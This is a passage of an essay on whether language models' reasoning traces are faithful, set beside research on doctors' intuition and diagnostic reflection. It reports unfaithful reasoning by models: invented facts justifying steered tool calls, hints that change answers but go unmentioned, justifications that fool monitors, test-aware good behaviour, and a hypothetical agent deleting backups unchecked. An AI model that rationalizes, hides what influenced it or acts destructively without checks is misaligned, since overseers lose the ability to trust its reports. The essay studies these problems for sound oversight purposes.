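Other researchers have had more success with reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. On two sets of requests, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before either model began its trace. The researchers then steered each model toward calling a tool on 100 requests from each set and away from it on 100. Steering at full strength reversed between 11%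 and 79% of the decisions (the paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%). Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

A user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responded that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using a tool, it wrote that the tool only adjusted the volume, speculated about what the user might want, and set the volume to 100.

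Two other models judged how each trace had changed, and they agreed on the category for 161 of the decisions that flipped toward calling a tool. Nearly all of these traces rationalized the new decision. In 108, the trace invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in another 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it for a weak reason, as with the volume.

Among the traces that flipped the other way, the judges agreed on 88, of which only 4 invented support and 61 hedged at length or wavered. For example, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether the tool also needed the name of the state, wrote almost three times as much as it had without steering, and asked for more information. Perhaps models invent support mainly when they act because acting requires a reason, while a doubt is enough to justify doing nothing. The judges knew which trace the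 researchers had steered and in which direction, so they may have been quick to see rationalization.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, suggests that a model's early answer to a multiple-choice question comes from its processing of the options. Before they began to reason, models from three families had registered whether each option was correct, in the last few tokens of the option and the punctuation after it. When the researchers steered this signal toward another option, the models confabulated a trace to support it. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

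### Hints that change the answer but not the explanation

Steering shows what a model can do with a planted answer. Nobody steers models in ordinary use, but a prompt can also plant an answer. According to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that reordering multiple-choice options could change up to 36% of a model's answers. The models' explanations did not reveal this influence. In a summary of the work, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin writes that clearly unfaithful explanations are very easy to find.

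Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had such training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influencing the model if the answer switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 cases.

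The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model, so such percentages evidently depend on the test as much as on the model.

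Acknowledgment rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed in a particular answer. The acknowledgment rate for this hint was 97.3% when measured by a search for telltale phrases, with a panel of models judging unclear cases. It was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Many traces must have mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as if it had been reached independently.

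The models were more likely to acknowledge hints that looked improper. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. This is mildly reassuring if a monitor is looking for cheating, but less so if it is checking whether the model is just trying to be consistent.

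Someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences. Words associated with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but they may have left it out only because the prompt asked them to pick one option.

Models can also fail to disclose reasons that appear in their own traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into traces, which changed the answers. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning 35.3% of the time when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme.

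More recent models still leave things out of their reasoning traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked for opinions on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or through a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. When an answer took the user's side, they checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views.

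All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when it was raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The gap matters because models working as agents get much of their information from tools.

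When a model didn't mention the evidence of the user's views, that evidence may sometimes have had no influence on its answer, leaving it nothing to disclose. Each question had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers across the conditions took the user's side, so an answer that ignored the evidence could easily have matched it by chance. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which the same model took a firm position without any evidence of the user's views, but chance matches could remain among the rest. If the models also paid less attention to evidence from tools, chance matches would be more common there and would widen the gap.

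*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that more acknowledgment of hints need not mean more faithfulness, because a trace can also be false by crediting a hint the model never used.

### The same answer to opposite questions

Researchers can find unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of questions with opposite answers. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one trace, it correctly reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern.

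By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when the researchers swapped the two places in the question, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these traces gave the reason that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. A monitor that saw only the first trace would have had no reason to suspect that the model would drop the argument in it when the places were swapped.

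The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean toward yes or no on that type of question, and the version it got wrong had to be the one whose correct answer went against this leaning. By this standard, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

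These rates are low for the better models. An earlier version of the test produced higher rates because some of its questions were ambiguous. The strict conditions also exclude many milder inconsistencies. None of the models is newer than 2025, and the rates did not fall consistently with each generation, so it is hard to predict how current models would do.

Changed wording might also have led the models to recall different facts and reason honestly from them to different answers. In a typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs differed in their facts but not in their argument. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes look motivated, because the model gives the correct value in one version and a wrong one in the other. But they had selected pairs in which the model did well on one version and badly on the other, so this pattern would be likely whatever the cause. Their stronger evidence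 is that in about 18% of the pairs, only the argument changed, which faulty recall cannot explain. Probes could also partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began.

The same paper gives a spontaneous example of non-entailment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2 that failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all larger n. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified this step as invalid, so it could detect the gap.

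The researchers found such shortcuts even on a competition held after the models' training data ended, so the models were not simply remembering published solutions. When they repeated problems that had produced a shortcut, the models took another one 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% for problems in general.

### Testing commercial models on medical questions

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so they have to vary the question and see how the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The models answered 92%, 86% and 89% correctly, respectively.

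In the first experiment, each model had to list up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret to mean that many of the stated reasons had not produced the answer.

That conclusion is too strong, because medical cases often contain several findings that support the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and a telling abnormality in his white blood cells. A doctor who had used all four findings to diagnose Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, would probably give the same diagnosis without the silver hair. The researchers also altered the question rather than the trace, which tests whether the model needed each finding but not whether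 it needed each written step.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that blacking out a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. But ChatGPT had only about eight wrong answers to correct, and for the other two models the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points in all three models because they lost more right answers than they gained.

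The second experiment tested for the kind of bias that Turpin and colleagues had found. The prompt contained three worked examples, all with B as the correct answer, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Either newer models resist this bias or these questions were too easy to reveal it.

Explicit hints had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy fell by 69, 65 and 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases and the other two almost never did, but Claude still followed wrong hints about as often as they did.

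A model may reasonably give weight to a user who claims to know the answer, much as the residents in the last section accepted many wrong suggestions when they had little time. But if the model's explanation cites only the patient's symptoms, it misleads the reader by seeming to confirm the user's answer independently. A doctor who typed in her own tentative diagnosis could then count it twice, like the pediatrician in the fever and cough case.

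The researchers studied the explanations the models gave to the user, and Young's results suggest that models disclose much less there than in their traces. Someone who could read the full reasoning might therefore find a higher rate of acknowledgment. Patients can't read it, and they may not be able to judge the answers well either. In a final experiment, five physicians found clear differences between the three models' responses to 30 questions from an online medical forum, while ten laypeople gave all three similar ratings.

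### Types of error and how to recognize them

An error in a trace does not prove that the answer came first. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates reasoning that justifies a predetermined answer from reasoning that breaks down, which can happen even when the model had no answer in mind. Lanham and colleagues also note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though it has more ways to go wrong.

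Several of these errors resemble ones that doctors make, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) argues that models show the same confirmation bias as people. The causes may differ, however. For example, a radiologist who makes such an error has usually misread an ambiguous shadow, whereas a steered model can invent a fact.

| Error | Cause | Visible sign | Medical counterpart |
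|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The model supplies the facts that a settled answer needs. | A false statement without which the answer would fail. Checking the facts exposes it. | Close. Experts reported twice as many signs of bronchiolitis in healthy children's X-rays when a note suggested the disease. |
| Non-entailment | The answer prevails over the written reasoning, or the model skips the step that would justify it. | The conclusion contradicts the premises or goes well beyond them. | None in the studies described so far. |
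| Shifting standards | The model uses whichever rule or fact favors the answer. | Often none in a single trace. Asking the reverse question exposes it. | Partial. Family doctors rated largely uninformative facts as support for the diagnosis they already favored. |
| Omitted cause | A hint, a user's opinion or a patient's trait affects the answer without appearing in the reasons. | None in the text. The answer changes when someone removes the cause. | Close. A patient's job led residents to misread an ECG, apparently without their knowing. |
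| Displayed doubt that is not there | The model goes on reviewing the options after it has settled on one. | Remarks such as "wait", or repeated passes over the options that add nothing new. Neither is reliable without a probe or forced answering. | Loose. Doctors' notes recorded examinations that observers could not confirm, which made the search look more thorough than it was. |

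## When answer-first reasoning is legitimate

A dermatologist who judges at a glance that a patch is melanoma is usually right, even if she can't say how she knew. Whether others should rely on her judgment is partly a philosophical question about whether it matters how a person came to believe something, and partly a practical question about what would show that her quick judgments can be trusted.

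### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long separated how someone arrives at an idea from what supports it. Hans Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. He thought that actual thinking is vague and often skips steps a complete argument needs. The theory of knowledge therefore replaces actual thinking with a "rational reconstruction", an orderly argument from the same starting point to the same conclusion. A mathematician's published proof is close to what he had in mind, because it may look nothing like the way she found the theorem. Reichenbach thought it unfair to object to such a reconstruction on the grounds that nobody actually thought that way.

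By this standard, the dermatologist's list of signs is acceptable. But a proof is unusual because a reader can check every step on the page. A reader of a radiology report can't tell whether the airway walls were thickened without looking at the film, and radiologists' judgments of such signs depend partly on the diagnosis they have in mind. If readers have to take some of the reasons on trust, it matters how the author arrived at them.

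In 1979, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates this with Arthur, who has good reasons for believing something but believes it only because he hopes it is true. His belief isn't justified, because his reasons didn't cause it. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception and memory generally qualify, but wishful thinking doesn't. The dermatologist's diagnosis at a glance is justified if such diagnoses of hers are mostly right, whatever explanation she gives afterward.

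Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he, or anyone, has such a power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was clearly unjustified, so reliability could not be enough. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments rely on a questionable idea of what it takes to be rational and responsible. Bob Beddor surveys recent theories that try to combine the two sides by requiring both reliability and evidence.

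An overseer can have good reason to trust answer-first reasoning without settling this dispute. Suppose a researcher has asked the clairvoyant where the President is on a thousand different days, checked every answer, and found him reliable. The researcher has an excellent reason to trust the clairvoyant, even though the clairvoyant may still have no reason to trust himself. A hospital can have the same kind of reason to trust a dermatologist who can't explain how she diagnoses at a glance, and a developer can have it for a model. Each of them needs a track record and some assurance that today's question is like the ones in it.

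### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career admiring how well intuition works. He studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if they foresaw no problem. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his own career showing how intuition fails, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Klein to map their disagreements. They found that they mostly agreed, and both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

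They concluded that intuition becomes skilled under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock picker has no such cues, however long he has practiced, because a stock's price would already reflect any public information that could predict how it will change.

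Feeling sure is a poor substitute for these conditions. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, which must have made him more confident.

Kahneman and Klein judge that medicine offers fairly reliable cues. The feedback, however, is often poor. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that doctors often never learn what happened to a patient, and that chance decides which cases they see. They describe a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause bleeding. For at least a year after one of their patients on warfarin had a severe bleed, physicians were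 about 20% less likely to prescribe it to patients with the same heart condition.

A doctor can therefore have excellent intuition about some problems and poor intuition about others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. A dermatologist who gets a biopsy report on every suspicious patch has good reason to trust her eye for melanoma, but less reason to trust her hunches about which patients will take their medicine if she never finds out whether they did.

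### Knowledge that doctors can't yet explain

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers interviewed them about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If the hospital had accepted only textbook reasons, the nurses would have had to keep quiet or give reasons that weren't their own.

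Family doctors describe similar feelings about cancer, often just a sense that the patient is unwell. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) combined four studies that recorded whether the doctor had a gut feeling and whether the patient turned out to have cancer. The odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had one (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). The results varied a great deal between studies because of one that looked at patients on a special pathway for suspected cancer. Without that study, the figure rose to 5.43.

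Even so, a gut feeling is far from a diagnosis. Across the four studies, only about 6% of the patients doctors had a gut feeling about had cancer (199 of 3,155), and more than half of the 448 cancers were in patients who had not raised such a feeling. In Spain, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings* followed 1,487 patients of 155 family doctors. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of the patients diagnosed with cancer within two months.

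These figures don't prove that gut feelings contain information nobody can put into words. Doctors most often named symptoms as the trigger, above all unexplained weight loss, which by itself multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 4.3. Doctors also looked harder for cancer when they had a gut feeling. In a Norwegian study, they investigated 89.5% of those patients and 30.6% of the others, so they may have missed more cancers among the others.

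Better evidence comes from Van den Bruel and colleagues' study of sick children, which the review cites. Among children whose symptoms pointed to a minor infection, serious illness was more likely if the doctor felt that something was wrong. Experience also seems to help, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. Among patients referred on a gut feeling in a Dutch study, 43% of those referred by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors.

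Doctors mostly use these feelings as a reason to examine the patient again, order a test or arrange another visit. A feeling can justify these steps even if it is wrong nine times out of ten.

### Five conditions for a model

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their conditions can be adapted to language models. An overseer can reasonably accept answer-first reasoning from a model if:

- someone has measured how accurately the model answers this kind of question without a trace, and the accuracy is high enough;
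- the case resembles those on which developers trained and tested the model;
- a reader can check the reasons without trusting the model;
- contrary evidence can still change the answer;
- the model doesn't falsely present the reasons as the way it reached the answer.

Overseers can measure a model's accuracy without a trace by telling it to give only its answer, as Cox and colleagues did with their small models. On the anachronism task, Gemma 2 9B was almost as accurate without a trace (87.4%) as with one (87.8%), but on sports questions it scored 77.8% without a trace and 89.0% with one. Results for one model don't carry over to another. On anachronisms, writing out the reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by almost 12 percentage points and lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's by more than 10.

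A model that has to answer at once may also work differently from one that can write first. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly (AUC 0.997). When it could reason first, a probe at the same point did little better than a prediction from the input text alone. So a model's accuracy without a trace shows how accurate an early answer would be, but not whether the model has already chosen an answer before it reasons.

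**Familiar cases.** Mathematics problems with checkable answers give a model the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. Human approval is less reliable. If raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound confident whether or not it is right, and its high ratings will mislead its developers, much as the typhoid physician's successes misled him. Test questions also tend to be tidier than real cases. A model that does well on one-paragraph case descriptions may do badly on a 200-page medical record in which two doctors contradict each other.

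A reader can check a reason that cites a laboratory value or a treatment guideline by looking it up, but she needs the film to check that an area on an X-ray is "slightly hazy".

She also has to do the checking, because an unchecked justification can apparently be worse than none. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a model trained on preferences that conflicted with the principles in its prompt. The model wrote plausible justifications for violating those principles. Smaller models that monitored its reasoning trace then accepted violations they would have caught from the response alone.

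**Openness to evidence.** A settled answer does no harm if it is right and new facts can still change it. Overseers can test whether a model's answer responds to new facts by using pairs of cases that differ in one decisive finding. For example, a model might diagnose a pulmonary embolism in the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement. If the overseer adds a scan that shows no clot in her lungs, the diagnosis should change.

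The answer should also withstand bad arguments, which many of the small models' answers about anachronisms did not. Cox and colleagues point out that when a model has a confident early answer and its trace is flawed, it may do better to return to that answer than to follow the trace. That would make the trace less faithful but the answer more accurate.

**The text doesn't misrepresent the order of events.** A text can do this without stating anything false. Norman and colleagues observed in their X-ray paper that doctors commonly list the findings first, then introduce the diagnosis with "therefore" or "so I conclude". This wording suggests that they collected the findings independently of the diagnosis. A model can avoid the problem by giving its answer first and labeling the rest as support. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a similar design for systems that act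 on what they see. The model produces its decision before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the decision.

It is harder for a model to give a true account of how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found features in the model that worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It may have had no access to its own method and given the textbook one instead, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

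A model that can't report how it reached an answer would do better to give no account of its method. But its answer shouldn't omit an influence that appears in its trace, as often happens with hints. Reading both the trace and the answer still misses some influences. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

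### Four cases

A recall question like the one about the New World Order easily meets most of these conditions. Developers can measure the model's accuracy on thousands of similar questions, and anyone can look up the answer. DeepSeek-R1 fell short mainly by writing as if it still had to recall the term, which does little harm on a quiz.

Answer-first reasoning can also be acceptable for a **routine diagnosis**. Suppose a hospital has tested a model on 2,000 past emergency patients, and its immediate diagnosis was right for 95% of them. A new patient arrives with a fever and a cough with green phlegm, and the model answers "pneumonia". A doctor can confirm the fever and order an X-ray. If the radiologist reads the X-ray before seeing the model's diagnosis, the reading provides independent evidence.

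That 95% is much less reassuring for an **unusual diagnosis**. If only 5 of the 2,000 patients had a particular rare disease, the model could have missed all of them and scored only a quarter of a percentage point lower. Its early answer may still be a useful suggestion, since it may have learned from descriptions of more rare diseases than any one doctor has seen. The doctor should treat that answer like her own gut feeling, as a reason to order a test that could prove it wrong.

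A confident diagnosis of pneumonia in a patient who has something rarer is more dangerous, because nothing prompts the doctor to look further. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case doesn't fit as a sign of real expertise. Hospitals could test models for this ability directly by including cases that match no common disease and counting how often the model flags the mismatch.

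The conditions are hardest to meet when an agent is about to take a risky action. Suppose an agent that runs a company's servers decides to delete some backups to free up space. The agent may have made that decision before its trace began, as Esakkiraja and colleagues found in simpler tool use. Some agents may not write a trace for a given step. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) aims to train agents to reason on some turns and act directly on others.

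An agent can reasonably open a file without deliberating first, because a mistake does little harm and the agent will notice it at the next step. Deleting a company's backups is riskier, because nobody will have tested the agent thousands of times on those files, and the company may not discover that someone needed them until they are gone. Even if the agent gives a good reason, such as that the files are duplicates, somebody has to check it before the deletion. A good record on other tasks shouldn't be enough to let the agent skip that check.

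*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also makes the standard depend on how dangerous the task is. It doesn't require traces to be completely faithful, and for tasks that aren't dangerous, it accepts unwritten reasoning unrelated to the model's stated thoughts.

Researchers can measure how early an agent decides. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses forced answering to find the point after which an agent's preferred action never changes, and also locates the sentence where the agent settles on that action in its text. If the agent commits long before that sentence, an overseer shouldn't read the text in between as open deliberation.

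### Where the comparison with doctors fails

A doctor's supervisor mainly wants the right diagnosis and can usually assume that the doctor wants it too. Overseeing a model also involves finding out what the model is trying to do, which is why Korbak and colleagues value traces as a way to notice misbehavior as well as mistakes.

A record of accurate answers is weak evidence about a model's motives. Suppose a model recommends drugs and is right 95 times out of 100, but its five mistakes all favor the same manufacturer. A hospital that only counts errors would miss this sign of bias. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave well only during tests. The five conditions can therefore justify trusting an answer, but they can't show that the model is safe.

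Models are much easier to test than doctors, though, because a dermatologist who has diagnosed a patch of skin once can't diagnose it again as if she had never seen it. A developer can run a model on one case a thousand times, with and without a reasoning trace, then change the patient's sex or remove a hint and run it again. Overseers who can run these tests have little excuse for relying on a model's general reputation instead.

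They also have more need to test, because one model can serve millions of people. Dermatologists make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch an error, but a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first copy's mistake.

The evidence on gut feelings transfers least well to models. Family doctors often reacted when a patient looked, sat or spoke differently than at earlier visits. A model that reads only the medical record doesn't have those cues. It may have learned other cues that nobody has named, but the cancer studies give no evidence of that.

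### Does tolerance invite rationalization?

A critic might say that overseers should never accept answer-first reasoning. If they accept it on easy questions, developers have less reason to train models whose answers depend on their reasoning, and answer-first reasoning could spread to hard questions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the trace as something a model learns, with contents that depend on training pressures.

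There is also some evidence that reasoning gets worse when the answer comes first. Developers sometimes create training data by giving a model the answer and having it write a trace that leads to it. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), seeing the answer anchors the model to it and makes its reasoning worse.

Many researchers already trust traces too much. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces reflect what the model computes. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did.

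These are good reasons for caution, but a ban would be hard to enforce, because readers can't tell from the text when the answer formed. If developers penalized a model for admitting that it had its answer early, the model might also learn to hide this by writing a more convincing account of a search. Something similar has happened in medicine. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, note that a gut feeling does not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral, although family doctors often rely on one. The 2020 review found that specialists had rejected some referrals based on gut feelings for lack of clinical evidence, and that the patients later turned out to have cancer. Some family doctors left their gut feelings out of referral letters.

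The five conditions also remove much of the reward for rationalizing. Overseers trust the answer based on measured accuracy and count the reasons only if someone has checked them, so the model gains nothing from a more persuasive justification. This works only if overseers disregard unchecked reasons, which the monitors in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* failed to do. The critic is right about cases where a mistake would be serious and nobody has time to check. In those cases, overseers should not let the model act on an early answer, however well it argues for it.

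## What catches a doctor's wrong diagnosis after it has been made

Trusting a doctor's first impression is much safer if wrong impressions get caught. She might catch the mistake herself by going back over the case, or a colleague might catch it. Researchers have tested several such checks, mostly by giving doctors written cases with known answers, and found that some of the most popular ones helped very little.

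### A second look without instructions

In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues gave 47 residents in Hamilton, Ontario, 16 written cases to diagnose quickly. They then asked the residents to reconsider every diagnosis and keep or change it. Half could reread the whole case, while the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph.

The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and they tended to change the less accurate ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, the diagnoses they changed averaged 0.64 before the change and 0.90 after it, while the ones they kept averaged 1.25. Sixteen diagnoses went from wrong or partly right to fully correct, and only three went from fully correct to partly right or wrong.

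But the residents changed only 28 (18%) of the 158 diagnoses that were completely wrong, and those 28 averaged only 0.50 afterward. (The paper's discussion describes the 18% as "revised correctly", but it is the share that the residents changed at all.) Across all cases, the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22.

Monteiro and colleagues think the residents didn't know enough to recognize their mistakes. That is plausible, because the residents who could reread the full case changed more diagnoses without becoming more accurate. However, the residents spent an average of 17 seconds on the second look, compared with 97 on the first. Some may have had the knowledge but not looked long enough to use it.

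### Structured reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who work in Rotterdam, developed a much more demanding kind of second look. They call it deliberate reflection, and it is the best-studied form of structured reflection, a fixed procedure for weighing a diagnosis against its rivals. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, give these steps:

1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
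2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be there if the diagnosis is right, but are not.
5. Name another diagnosis that would be possible if the first is wrong, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it and for any further alternatives.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

In one example, a 48-year-old former smoker has had three attacks of breathlessness during exertion, each passing within hours. A medical student's first diagnosis was asthma. The wheezing and the pattern of attacks supported it, while the man's age and lack of allergies counted against it. The student also noted that asthma should have made him take longer to breathe out, but the case description didn't include this. The student then assessed pulmonary embolism and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common illness of long-term smokers,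 in the same way and still ranked asthma first.

Step 4 is probably the step doctors are least likely to do unprompted. A doctor can notice a finding that is present without looking for it, but she notices a missing one only if she compares the patient with her illness script for the disease.

Mamede's group tested the procedure against availability bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). They had 36 internal medicine residents evaluate the diagnoses of six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The average scores, out of 4, were:

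| Residents | Quick diagnosis, no similar case before | Quick diagnosis, similar case before | Same similar cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents' results were consistent with availability bias. They did worse on cases that resembled earlier ones, and they gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as residents who hadn't seen it (an average of 1.44 times each, compared with 0.72). When they then reflected on the cases, they regained most of the lost accuracy.

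The first-year residents did better on the cases that should have misled them. Each group had only 18 people, both differences were barely significant, and the researchers found no bias when they combined the two years. Staal, Alsma and colleagues later used the same method and found no significant bias either. So the experiment is better evidence for reflection, which raised scores in both years, than for the bias that reflection was meant to correct. But the residents were seeing these cases for the second time, so some or all of the gain might have come from looking again rather than from the six steps.

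A later experiment produced the bias more convincingly. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two infections, Q fever or Legionnaires' disease. Six hours later, in a seemingly unrelated study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection brought accuracy back to the level of residents who had not read the misleading entry. They report similar recoveries when a striking but irrelevant symptom had misled doctors, and when the patient in the case was rude or aggressive.

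Reflection may also keep doctors from accepting one another's mistakes. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of teaching in orthopaedics, describes an experiment in which 79 residents read cases that came with a referral diagnosis. They confirmed 25.9% of the misleading diagnoses without reflection and 17.6% with it. Reflection also raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0% when the referral diagnosis was correct, so it did not simply make them more suspicious of referral diagnoses.

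### Hard cases and enough knowledge

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, had 42 residents in Brazil diagnose 16 simple and complex cases. Reflection improved their accuracy on the complex cases but made no difference on the simple ones, which they could already recognize.

When the group repeated this comparison with residents and medical students, residents again gained only on complex cases, where their accuracy rose by more than 35%. The students gained on simple cases, but on complex cases they did worse after reflecting than when they answered at once. Mamede and Schmidt conclude that reflection works by helping people retrieve and reorganize what they know, so it can't help someone who doesn't know the disease. A student who knows little about pulmonary embolism presumably lists the wrong findings for it and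 may then abandon a correct first guess.

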